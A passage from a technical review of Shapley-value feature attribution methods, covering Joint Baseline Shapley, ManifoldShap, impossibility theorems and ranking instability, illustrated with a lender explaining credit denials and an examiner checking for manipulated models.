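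Adding a constant to every score can also change the attributions, because the constant is multiplied by p. If a lender started its scores at 300 instead of 0, the applicants' ranking would stay the same, but the list of reasons could change.

### The census test

Yeh and colleagues tested their value function on census records with twelve features, using a network that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. They had biased the data so that the prediction rose with the feature "sex". They then made a second network whose output fell with that feature on inputs far from the data. The two networks gave the same prediction for over 99% of test cases (over 98% according to the paper's appendix). Their predicted probabilities differed by 0.01 on average where the predictions matched and by 0.07 where they didn't.

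To estimate p, the researchers trained a classifier to tell real rows from rows with some features masked. They averaged the attributions over 100 people, repeated the test on five splits of the data, and scaled each set of attributions so that its absolute values added up to one.

| Value function | Credit for "sex" after the change |
|---|---|
| Baseline and interventional | Turned negative |
| Conditional, estimated by sampling | Fell by more than half |
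| Conditional, estimated by a second model | Fell by more than half |
| Joint baseline, with fixed or random baselines | Fell slightly |

The results for baseline and interventional values match the theory. The conditional results are harder to interpret. For the version that uses a second model, Yeh and colleagues altered that second model. Its validation error barely changed, from 0.0278 to 0.0277, so an examiner who checked the error would not have noticed the tampering. This is a real risk if the lender supplies the estimator, but it's a different risk from a hostile f. Joint Baseline Shapley also needs an estimator, the classifier for p, which the researchers didn't tamper with.

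The sampled version used the same density estimate as Joint Baseline Shapley. The researchers kept the classifier's output between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability, so even an impossible row still had a little weight in the conditional average, which may explain part of the fall. In Frye and colleagues' similar experiment on census data, the conditional values for sex stayed close to each other.

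A test on photographs supports the view that Joint Baseline Shapley explains f × p rather than f, the model's output. Yeh and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 50 images and measured how quickly f × p and f fell, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. Joint Baseline Shapley scored lower than baseline Shapley values for f × p (0.207 against 0.27) but higher for f alone (0.549 against 0.504).

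### A model whose only input gets no credit

Taufiq and colleagues constructed a case in which the two quantities have nothing in common. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard bell curves, and let f = exp(x1²/2), which ignores x2. The density is

p = (1/2π) × exp(−x1²/2) × exp(−x2²/2).

The two factors with x1 cancel in the product, leaving f × p = (1/2π) × exp(−x2²/2). This doesn't depend on x1, so Joint Baseline Shapley gives x1 an attribution of zero for every applicant and every baseline.

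For example, between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the output rises from 1 to about 7.39. Baseline Shapley values give x1 the whole rise of 6.39. Joint Baseline Shapley gives x1 nothing and x2 about −0.063, even though the output depends only on x1, and so the total has the wrong sign. This breaks none of Yeh and colleagues' axioms. Because p varies with x2, the dummy axiom doesn't require x2's attribution to be zero.

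Taufiq and colleagues computed attributions for 500 points using the version of the method that averages over random baselines, and x2 ranked first at every one. They treated interventional values as correct. Strictly, those values don't exist here, because the average of f over the data is infinite, but the fixed-baseline calculation leads to the same conclusion without them.

This f wouldn't arise by accident, because it cancels the density exactly, but milder errors appear in ordinary models. When Taufiq and colleagues used f = x1 and two features with a correlation of 0.85, the random-baseline version ranked x2 first for about 20% of points. They also tried fifty features, each pair correlated at 0.9, with a model that outputs x1 on 99.9% of the data. The same method ranked x1 first for 17.5% of points with the roughest estimate of the density, 10% with the best estimate and 13.1% with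 the exact density. A better density estimate therefore wouldn't fix the problem. Their proposed alternative, ManifoldShap, uses the density only to determine which inputs count as realistic.

### Changing the units

For continuous features, density depends on the units. Converting a feature x to z divides the density at each point by the slope of z with respect to x, so density rises where the conversion squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them out. A linear conversion, such as from dollars to euros, divides every density by the same number and leaves each feature's share of the credit unchanged, but a nonlinear conversion can change the shares.

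Suppose a model scores farms by f = x1 and ignores x2, the side length of a square field in kilometres. The two features are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so their joint density is 1 throughout that range. For a farm at (0.8, 0.8) and a baseline at (0.4, 0.4), Joint Baseline Shapley attributes the whole 0.4 change in score to x1 and none of it to x2.

Now suppose the form asks for the field's area, x2², instead. The slope of the area with respect to the side is 2·x2, so the density becomes 1/(2·x2):

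| Present features | Output | Density | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| field | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The attributions are now 0.375 for x1 and −0.375 for the field. The farm, the baseline and the score are the same as before, and the model still does not use the field. Baseline Shapley values would not change, because they use only the model's outputs.

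In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) study the same dependence in methods that flag low-density inputs as abnormal. They show that, under weak conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can make any density constant. When features are independent, converting each one to its percentile rank is enough. Joint Baseline Shapley values then equal baseline Shapley values, and no input within the data's range counts as rare under the robustness axiom. In those units, the earlier change for people with x2 of at least 5 would have ε = 1 instead of 0.0000006. When features depend on each other, the conversion has to mix them, so the new coordinates no longer correspond to single fields on a form.

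Yes/no features avoid the problem because their rows have probabilities, which don't depend on units. For continuous features, *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) points out that a change of units leaves the ratio of two densities the same, since it divides both by the same number. An analyst could multiply f by p/q, where q is some reference density, but would then have to justify the choice of q. The classifier in the census test estimates a ratio of this kind, between the densities of real and masked rows. Yeh and colleagues treat the density of the masked rows as constant. An ideal classifier would return the same ratio in any units, so attributions computed this way might stay the same if side length were replaced by area, but the uniqueness theorem is about p itself.

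## 2023: restricting interventions to realistic inputs

Joint Baseline Shapley values resist changes on rare inputs, but they explain output times density. Taufiq and colleagues wanted the same resistance while explaining the output itself. Their method, ManifoldShap, overwrites fields as the interventional rule does, then discards every composite row outside a chosen region Z of realistic inputs. The density can help decide which rows lie in Z, but it no longer multiplies the output.

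### Overwrite, then discard

The value function is the average output after setting the features in S to the applicant's values, given that the result lies in Z. With overwriting as defined earlier, it is a ratio of two averages over past applicants X:

v(S) = E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) × 1Z ] / E[ 1Z ],

where 1Z is 1 if the composite row lies in Z and 0 if it doesn't.

In the lender's data, let Z be the four rows that real applicants can produce. For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1), suppose only x1, the address on the form, is present. Setting x1 to 1 changes the four kinds of past applicant to (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The addresses differ in two of these rows, which are therefore outside Z, so ManifoldShap discards them and averages the output over the other two. The hostile model outputs 1 for both, so v({x1}) = 1, compared with 3/4 under the interventional rule.

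The other coalitions also have the same values as under the conditional rule, so the attributions for both models are again (1/4, 0, 1/4). Half the credit goes to an address field that the honest model never reads.

ManifoldShap and the conditional rule differ when features are correlated but don't determine each other. In the district where account holders were more likely to have a favoured address, the conditional rule gave the savings account 2/24, even in the honest model. ManifoldShap still gives it zero, because overwriting the savings field there never produces an unrealistic row and so never changes which past applicants enter the average.

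### Choosing Z

Taufiq and colleagues suggest several ways to choose Z. An analyst can keep every input whose density exceeds a cutoff ε. She can also choose what share α of the data to keep, such as 99.9%, and set the cutoff to match. If the cutoff is above zero, no region of smaller volume holds as much of the data. Or she can train a classifier to tell real rows from rows with some fields altered. With any of these methods, she replaces 1Z in both averages with an estimate of whether each composite lies in Z.

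The density is hard to estimate when there are many features. One standard method places a small bump on each data point and adds up the bumps. Its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)) for n points and d features, so halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data with two features and about 11,600 times as much with fifty. For larger problems, Taufiq and colleagues suggest a neural network that computes a lower bound on the density. If the network's density model is accurate, using this bound can exclude realistic inputs from Z but never include unrealistic ones.

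A density cutoff also depends on units. In the earlier example of square fields, no cutoff could separate rare side lengths from common ones. But if the form asks for area instead, a cutoff that keeps 90% of farms drops those with sides over 0.9 km.

The applicant must lie in Z, because otherwise v(N) has no row to average. If Z holds 99.9% of the data, one applicant in a thousand gets no explanation. American credit law has no exception for these applicants, so the lender would need another method for them.

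### Two guarantees

Suppose a maker changes the model so that the size of the change times the density is at most δ at every input. Where the density exceeds ε, the change must be less than δ/ε, and so must any average of such changes. ManifoldShap with density cutoff ε therefore meets the robustness axiom of Yeh and colleagues with T = 1/ε. Lowering the cutoff admits more inputs and weakens the bound.

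That axiom conflicted with completeness for applicants whose density is below 1/(2T), which here is ε/2. ManifoldShap avoids the conflict because it never explains those applicants. For all other applicants, its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output inside Z.

Taufiq and colleagues also propose a test for changes to the model that are small inside a region Z′ but can be any size outside it. A value function v is T-robust on Z′ if changing the model by at most δ inside Z′ changes v(S) by at most T × δ. ManifoldShap passes with T = 1 for any Z′ that contains Z, because it evaluates the model only inside Z.

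The other value functions fail this test whenever Z′ leaves out some of the data. The interventional and conditional rules both set v(∅) to the average output over all past applicants. If Z′ holds 99.9% of them and the maker raises the output by K for the rest, v(∅) rises by K/1000, and the maker can make K as large as they like. Joint Baseline Shapley fails because the maker can divide K by the density, as described earlier.

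Those proofs work only if the model's outputs can be arbitrarily large. If the model outputs probabilities, the same change moves v(∅) by at most 0.001, so the conditional rule's failure hardly matters. The interventional rule is still vulnerable, because overwriting produces composites outside Z′ far more often than real applicants fall outside it.

Taufiq and colleagues also argue that ManifoldShap is the best approximation to interventional values among robust methods. They prove that, among value functions that average f over some distribution of inputs and are robust on Z, none uses a distribution closer to the interventional one, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event. However, any distribution that stays in Z and gives no part of it less weight than the interventional distribution does is equally close. ManifoldShap divides the weight of the discarded rows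 among the remaining rows in proportion to their existing weights, but moving all of it to a single row in Z would give an equally close distribution. Even the closest distribution can be far from the interventional one. When only x1 is present in the lender's example, half the weight has to move.

### Testing ManifoldShap with a known answer

In their main synthetic experiment, Taufiq and colleagues used two features that follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.85. The original model outputs x1 and ignores x2. The altered model matches it on a region holding 99.9% of the data and adds 5·x2 everywhere else. They computed attributions for 500 points and counted how often feature 2 ranked first:

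| Value function | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | Over 50% |
| Conditional | Over 30% | More than ManifoldShap |
| Joint baseline, random baselines | About 20% | More than ManifoldShap |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

The conditional figure for the original model comes from the expected output given x2, which is 0.85·x2. Feature 2 receives half of that, and feature 1 receives the rest of x1. Feature 2 therefore ranks first whenever x1 lies between 0 and 0.85·x2, which happens about 32% of the time.

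ManifoldShap's rise from 4% to 10% is unexpected because the two models agree inside the region, so under the guarantee above its attributions shouldn't have changed at all. The increase must come from the calculation, perhaps from random sampling or from a mismatch between the region used to alter the model and the one used to explain it. The guarantee therefore didn't hold exactly for the computed numbers, even with only two features.

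ManifoldShap also did well with 100, 200 and 500 features, where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. The model returned x1 on 99.9% of the data and x1 + 10·x2 elsewhere. Interventional values ranked feature 2 first for more than 90% of points. ManifoldShap ranked feature 1 first for more than 80% of points, while conditional and joint baseline values each ranked it first for less than half. Conditional values did worse as the number of features grew, because more features were correlated with x1 and shared its credit.

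Taufiq and colleagues then adapted the test that Slack and colleagues used against SHAP. One dataset covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and the other described crime in communities across the United States. Inside Z, the classifier used only race for the defendants and only the white share of the population for the communities. Outside Z, it used only invented columns, which copied the race variable about 90% of the time and were zero otherwise.

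For the 500 people or communities tested in each dataset, interventional, conditional and joint baseline values all ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of them and gave the invented columns zero. The difference is striking, but this is a weak test of security because the researchers altered the model outside the region ManifoldShap used, where the theory already guaranteed that changes would have no effect. A harder test would give the model's maker and its examiner different estimates of where the data lie.

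### The price in accuracy

ManifoldShap is guaranteed to give zero to a feature that the model ignores only if the feature also doesn't affect whether a row lies in Z. The savings account meets that condition, but the address in the credit file doesn't. Taufiq and colleagues defend the exception by comparing f with a second model that equals f inside Z and zero outside it. Both models give the same outputs on realistic inputs, but the second uses the feature, so in the researchers' view a zero would be misleading. The dummy axiom again conflicts with equal treatment of models that agree on the data, and ManifoldShap favours equal treatment.

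The width of Z determines how much of the dummy axiom survives. Suppose two credit bureaus always report the same debt level, uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and the model outputs the first bureau's figure, x1. Let Z contain every pair of figures that differ by less than w. For an applicant with 0.8 in both fields, the attributions add up to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3:

| w | Past values of x1 kept when only x2 is present | v({x2}) | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
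|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 1 | All | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

With a wide region, the unused feature gets no credit, but the maker of a misleading model still has plenty of unrealistic inputs to exploit. Making the region narrow removes those inputs but also splits the credit equally between the used and unused features, as the conditional rule would.

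Taufiq and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. With f = x1 and a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap's values for the unused feature were spread about as widely as the conditional values. In another test, x2 was a sine wave of x1 with a little noise. ManifoldShap matched the interventional values when Z held all the data. As Z shrank, the values for x2 spread out, and they were no longer centred on zero once Z held only 80% of the data.

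*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a theoretical example that is an extreme case of this. A model with two features is constant on each cell of a square grid, and all the data lie in the cells along the diagonal. The applicant's interventional values depend only on her own output, the average output, and the outputs in the other cells of her row and column, which no real input reaches. A model of any given accuracy can therefore have the interventional values of a quite different model. ManifoldShap would discard those other cells, leaving only the applicant's own cell in her row and column. Each feature then gets exactly half the difference between her output and the average, whatever the model is. Nobody could manipulate these values, but they also don't show how the model uses its features.

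### Who draws the boundary

If the lender supplies the classifier for Z, it can exploit the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts (1, 0, 0), an impossible row with a favoured address on the form but not in the file. With only x1 present, the average for the hostile model now includes that row's output of 0, so v({x1}) falls from 1 to 2/3. Adding the savings account raises the average back to 1, so the savings account receives an attribution of 1/18, out of a total of 1/2. Its attribution under the honest model is still zero.

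Rejecting a real row causes errors too. If the classifier leaves out (1, 0, 1), approved applicants without a savings account, then (1, 1, 1) gets a credit of 1/18 for her savings account even under the honest model. More seriously, the guarantee that changes outside Z don't affect attributions would let the lender start refusing everyone in the omitted group without changing anyone else's attributions. The refused applicants would lie outside Z and have no attributions of their own, so the attributions would not reveal the discrimination.

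An examiner can reduce these risks by estimating Z herself, from records the lender can't edit, and by withholding her classifier until the lender has finalized its model. She should also convert the classifier's score to a yes or no. If an impossible row keeps even 1% of its weight in the average, a lender whose model has no upper limit on its outputs can offset the reduced weight by making the output on that row very large.

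Ordinary estimation error seems less dangerous than deliberate error. In the fifty-feature test described earlier, Taufiq and colleagues also computed ManifoldShap with each density estimate. It ranked the correct feature first for 79.9% of points when the mean squared error of the density was 395, 80.2% when the error was 64, and 81.0% with the exact density. This makes sense when the analyst sets the cutoff to keep a fixed share of the data, because then only the order of the densities matters. For example, an estimate ten times too high everywhere would give the same Z.

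### How far attributions can move

Lin and colleagues studied the question from the other side, asking how much attributions can change for a given change in the model. Their bounds cover the many methods that remove features and compare the outputs. Suppose that two models differ by at most η inside some region, that their outputs never exceed B in size, and that a share Q of the filled-in rows lands in the region. Then v(S) can differ between the models by at most

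η × Q + 2B × (1 − Q).

The models differ by at most η inside the region and by at most 2B outside it, since one output could be B and the other −B. When few composites are realistic, Q is close to 0 and the bound is almost uninformative. ManifoldShap discards every composite outside Z, so Q = 1 for that region and its guarantee of T = 1 follows. The conditional rule also has Q = 1 only if the region contains everything the data can produce.

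The bound on v(S) also bounds the attributions. If each v(S) changes by at most η, each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) changes by at most 2η, and so does the Shapley value that averages them. With d features, the Euclidean distance between the two models' attributions is therefore at most 2√d × η. For baseline and interventional values, η is the largest difference between the models at any input. For conditional values, it is only the largest difference on the data, and for ManifoldShap, by the same argument, it is only the largest difference in Z.

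These limits are loose. The lender's two models differ by 1 on impossible rows. The bound for baseline Shapley values is therefore 2√3, or about 3.5, while the actual distance between (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is about 0.8. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case bounds are often much too conservative.

They also ran a small test with two identical features. One model gave the first a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 0, and the other model swapped the weights. The two models' conditional attributions were almost equal, while their baseline and interventional attributions could differ greatly. When the researchers lowered the correlation between the features, the models' outputs on the data began to differ and the conditional rule lost some of its advantage.

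The conditional rule has this stability but gives a weaker guarantee that similar applicants get similar explanations. If a model's steepness is at most L, then v(S) is no steeper than L under baseline or interventional removal. Under conditional removal, the limit is L + 2BM, where B is the maximum absolute value of the model's output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features shifts as the known ones change. For two normally distributed features and outputs between −1 and 1, Lin and colleagues' formula adds about 2.5 to L at a correlation of 0.85 and about 10 at 0.99.

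An attribution method can be robust to model changes without being useful. As Lin and colleagues point out, a method that assigns zero to every feature is perfectly robust. They also checked whether large changes to a model alter its attributions. When they replaced all the weights of a network that rated wines with random numbers, removal-based attributions lost nearly all correlation with the originals, while those from Integrated Gradients kept a correlation of about 0.5.

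A worst-case bound treats a change that affects one applicant in a million like a change that affects everybody. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) measures both the change in the model and the change in attributions by their average squared size over real inputs. On that measure, a small change to the model can change conditional attributions only by a limited amount, but it can change interventional attributions without limit. The interventional rule becomes stable only if the average also covers the composites it uses. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) proves similar bounds for explanations of a model's bias between groups. These guarantees hold only for applicants on average, so one applicant's letter could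 still change completely.

Miroshnikov and colleagues also show that if an examiner sorts features into independent groups and treats each group as one player, the interventional and conditional values are equal, so she does not have to choose between the rules. The lender's two addresses and its savings account form such groups.

### Tests and tools since 2023

Later work has looked for other ways to keep perturbed inputs realistic. *EMaP* (Vu, 2025) moves inputs at right angles to the data's surface, because this preserves the overall shape of the data better than moving them in other directions. Anders and colleagues had removed those same directions from gradients. The two choices are compatible, because EMaP uses the directions to choose which inputs to try, and Anders and colleagues were deciding which parts of the gradient to report. In experiments, EMaP helped existing explanation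 methods withstand a known attack.

According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for models made of decision trees, still use the interventional rule by default. A lender that keeps the default settings therefore gets the version most exposed to changes in how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

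Checks on explanations can have the same weakness. A common check is to alter the features an explanation ranks highly and measure how much the output changes. Sarpong and Commey warn that an explanation can score well only because the model breaks down on unrealistic inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) applied two such checks to the models Slack and colleagues had built to hide their use of race or gender, and the models misled the checks as well. The paper recommends judging explanations only on realistic inputs. Otherwise, an examiner might alter the race field in such a model's input, see little change in the output, and reject a ManifoldShap explanation that had correctly ranked race first.

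## 2022 to 2026: what complete and linear attributions cannot tell a user

ManifoldShap and competing methods guard against changes to a model on inputs that no applicant could submit. An attribution can still mislead when every input is realistic and nobody has tampered with the model. A refused applicant usually wants to know what would happen if she slightly changed one fact about herself. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that complete and linear attributions can't guarantee her a better answer than random guessing.

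### A guess with two ways to be wrong

Suppose a user wants to know how f behaves when feature j moves by up to δ from the applicant's value. She considers two possible behaviours, for example that the output rises as the feature increases or that it falls. Knowing nothing about the model except the attributions, she picks one of the two, perhaps partly at random.

Her *specificity* is the lowest probability, over all the rising models, that she correctly answers "rising". Her *sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all the falling models, that she correctly answers "falling". If she ignored the attributions and answered "falling" 30% of the time, she would have a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for any such blind guess. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can bring the sum above 1.

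"Linear" here is a condition only on models that are sums of one-feature functions, f = f1(x1) + … + fd(xd). Feature j must receive the attribution it would get if fj were the whole model. Completeness, the dummy axiom and ordinary linearity together imply this condition. The equal split among all features fails it, and so do conditional Shapley values when features are correlated. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore prove their theorem for interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, and expect that a different proof would work for conditional values. When features are independent, interventional and conditional values are equal, so the theorem already covers both.

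The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can take values below xj − δ and above xj + δ, and that the baseline sometimes falls there. Second, it assumes that the possible models include ones that follow either candidate behaviour near the applicant and straight lines elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Yes/no features don't meet the first assumption, and linear models don't meet the second. A user who knows that a model is linear can find its slope by dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline average.

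### A proof with one feature

Suppose a lender's score f(t) depends only on t, how many years the applicant has been in her current job. Past applicants' values of t are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and hers is 1. Completeness then requires the attribution to t to be f(1) minus the average score of past applicants. The attribution doesn't depend on the slope of f at t = 1.

We can therefore fix the score's behaviour between 0 and 2 and use the slope above 2 to adjust the average. Each unit of slope above 2 adds ½ to the average. All the models below give the applicant a score of 1:

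| Score from t = 0 to 2 | Slope above 2 if the attribution is 0 | Slope above 2 if the attribution is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, f = t | −1 | −3 |
| Flat, f = 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Falling, f = 2 − t | 1 | −1 |

Let p be the probability that the user answers "falling" when the attribution is 0. The rising model in the middle column limits her specificity to 1 − p, and the falling model limits her sensitivity to p, so their sum can't exceed 1. Halving the scores in that column would keep them between 0 and 1 without changing any attribution, so the proof doesn't rely on extreme outputs. If the model has other features that don't affect its output, the special linearity condition gives t the same attribution as before and the others zero, so the user sees identical lists.

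The bottom right entry is the straight line f = 2 − t. Each extra year in the job lowers this score, but the applicant's attribution for t is positive because she has fewer years than average. If she stayed longer because the attribution is positive, her score would fall.

Every value of t from 0 to 4 lies within the data distribution, so conditional values and ManifoldShap with the whole range as its region would give the same numbers. Keeping to realistic inputs therefore doesn't help here.

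### Locally inert is not inert everywhere

In both flat models, t is locally inert for this applicant, but its attribution is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The dummy axiom allows an attribution of 1 because t changes the score above 2, so it isn't inert everywhere.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that completeness rules out an obvious repair, which is to require zero attribution for locally inert features as well. Its example is a model with two features that outputs 0 when x1 is negative and 1 otherwise. At an input where x1 is far above zero, small changes to either feature leave the output unchanged, so the stronger axiom would give both features zero. But if the baseline has a negative x1, completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1.

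The ordinary dummy axiom guarantees that a feature with a nonzero attribution changes the output for some input. A user who answered "active" whenever the attribution was nonzero would never be wrong about a feature that is inert everywhere, so her specificity would be 1. Her sensitivity would be 0, because the rising model in the middle column uses t but t's attribution is zero. The two again add up to 1, as they do for someone who always answers "inert". This worst-case measure therefore doesn't reflect the fact that her "active" answers are always correct.

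People do make the inference in the other direction. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on overall survival. The rising model shows why that conclusion doesn't follow.

### Where the gradient does better

The plain gradient at t = 1 is 1, 0 or −1 for the three behaviours, whatever happens above 2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough δ, a user with the gradient can distinguish without error between models whose output changes by at most δε/2 within a distance of δ and models whose output changes by more than δε within that distance. Complete and linear attributions can't guarantee this, however small δ is.

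The proof has a gap, because how small δ must be depends on the model. The function c(t − 1)² has a slope of zero at t = 1 for every c, just as a constant does, but it changes by cδ² within a distance of δ, so no single δ works for every c. The result is correct if the models' curvature near the applicant is at most some number C, in which case any δ up to ε/(2C) works. The comparison with complete and linear attributions still holds, because the models in the table are all straight lines near t = 1.

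The gradient describes only small changes, so our applicant can't use it to find out what three more years in the job would do to her score. Anders and colleagues showed that a model's maker can freely choose the gradient in directions that lead away from the data, so a large component may describe a change that no applicant could make.

### Do trained models behave this badly?

The theorem concerns the worst model in a very large class, and people don't deploy arbitrary models, so it doesn't establish how often a trained model would mislead a user. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that any short summary of a model must be the same for some pair of different models. They prove that the pair can also differ in exactly the behaviour the user is asking about, and that there are infinitely many such pairs.

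They give an average-case result for the models f = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of models if the baseline average of xⁿ is between ½ and 1. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline average of x is zero. With n = 2 and baseline values of 0.8 and −0.8 in equal numbers, this assumption holds and the signs differ for about 31% of models. But if the baseline is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, the signs differ for only 15%. The stated lower limit is therefore wrong in general, although an error rate of 15% would still be bad for models this simple.

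Their experiments used five tables of data, including one of credit approvals, and three collections of small images. On each of these eight datasets, they trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random seeds, and picked 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. This gave them the correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

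SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Three local methods (the gradient, an average of gradients at nearby inputs, and LIME) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a slope to be informative over a wider range.

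The result for the first question is less damaging than it looks. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted that raising a feature would help if its attribution exceeded some threshold, a rule they chose because others had used attributions this way. In a linear model with slope w, the attribution is w times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, so it has the wrong sign for everyone below the baseline. If people are spread evenly around an average baseline, the rule does no better than chance even on a linear model, where dividing the attribution by that difference would give the right answer every time. Setting the baseline to each feature's lowest value removes the problem because nobody is below it. Integrated Gradients generally scored better with that baseline than with the average, though often still close to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence against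 this use of attributions than about the information they contain.

The worst case is the right one to study when the model's maker is hostile, because she chooses the model. But a lender couldn't swap one model in the table for another unnoticed, because other applicants' scores would change. If the outputs on the data are fixed and the baseline is the distribution of past applicants, then t's attribution in the one-feature example is fixed too. To change attributions without changing decisions, the lender still has to use inputs outside the data. The theorem does show that an applicant can draw a false conclusion from an honest lender's letter, and that a dishonest lender can let her do so without altering anything.

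### Asking the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on a specific question and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of a feature, and we want to detect any change of at least ε within a distance of δ. If such a change occurs, the output differs from its starting value along a stretch at least ε/L long. A random query in the range therefore finds the difference with probability at least ε/(Lδ), and n queries all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. If the output never changes, no query gives a false alarm. The paper's formula uses 2ε instead of ε, which is correct when the stretch extends on both sides of the largest change.

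For one feature, evenly spaced queries are better still. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five of them give a certain answer. Changing several features together takes many more queries. With ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries to detect an effect more than 90% of the time. The same calculation for twenty features gives about 200 million.

An examiner testing a model built to mislead can limit such queries to rows that real applicants could have, as in the earlier test of the savings account. A lender could also run the queries for an applicant who has no access to the model, and report the answer instead of an attribution.

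### Rankings that depend on the random seed

A denial letter lists reasons in order, so the ranking may matter more than the numbers. The ranking theorem that Caraker and colleagues checked in Lean is about a feature's importance across many people, such as its average absolute Shapley value. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first is more important in that model. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model under consideration, and *total* if it orders every pair of features.

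Suppose one model gives income more importance than the debt-to-income ratio, and another gives it less. A total ranking must put one of the features first. If the ranking is stable, it puts the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. This proof assumes only that two such models exist, and they are easy to find when the two features play symmetric roles in the data. In that case, swapping the two inputs of any model that gives more importance to one feature produces an equally accurate model that gives more importance to the other.

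The paper uses "complete" to mean that a ranking is total, not that attributions add up. It also wrongly credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, since Integrated Gradients satisfies both.

How much correlated features differ in importance depends on the type of model. For boosted trees, which are added one at a time to correct earlier errors, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the importance of the favoured feature and that of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this ratio is 5.26. When they trained such models and counted how often each feature was used, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep. A proof checked in Lean shows that the formula follows from their assumptions about how trees choose features, but the measurements show that those assumptions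 are only rough.

They found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, found that attribution maps from models trained with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter. Equally accurate networks rarely have the identical outputs that implementation invariance requires, although the study presents the low correlations as a tension with that axiom.

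Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of many retrained models and reporting a tie when two features come out equal. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate at which correlated features swapped ranks from 16–19% to 3–4%. Some pairs need more models, such as two measurements in a breast cancer dataset that still swapped ranks 29.8% of the time with 25 models but not with 50. However, the averaged ranking describes a family of models, and only one of them was used to refuse the applicant. A lender that must give the reasons for its own model's decision can't simply substitute the averaged ranking.

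A dishonest lender can exploit this by retraining until the model ranks its preferred feature first. If income and the debt-to-income ratio each come first in about half of training runs, as in the earlier lending example, a lender that would rather cite income needs about two runs on average. The lender doesn't have to change the model's behaviour on impossible inputs, and an examiner who sees only the final model can't tell whether the lender picked it for its ranking or got that ranking by chance. The examiner could require the lender to commit to a random seed before training.

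### Games that Shapley values cannot tell apart

Shapley values compress the values of all 2^d coalitions of d features into d numbers. Because this compression is linear, adding a game whose Shapley values are all zero to any other game doesn't change the result. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a known description of these games. One is the constant game. The others come from choosing a set T of two or more players and assigning the value 1 to any coalition that contains exactly one of them. The members of T are interchangeable and the full coalition has value zero, so every player's share is zero.

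Li and colleagues study how well Shapley values rank players. Suppose we add players one at a time in ranked order and score the order by summing the coalition's value after each addition, so that a good ranking reaches high values early. If players 1, 2 and 3 contribute 3, 2 and 1 regardless of who else is present, the best order is 1, 2, 3, and the Shapley values give the same order. If we then add 4 to the value of every coalition with exactly one of players 1 and 2, the Shapley values stay the same, but the order 1, 3, 2 scores 21 and the Shapley order only 18. Li and colleagues prove that with three or more players the possible orders fall into at least two groups, and that any game can be changed, without changing its Shapley values, so that all the best orders are in any chosen group. They also give two four-player games in which ranking by Shapley value produces the best possible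 order, but in the sum of those games it produces the worst.

A hostile maker can use the same games to hide behaviour. Take the lender's honest model, x1, and add a multiple of the game for the two address fields:

f = x1 + c × (x1 + x3 − 2x1x3).

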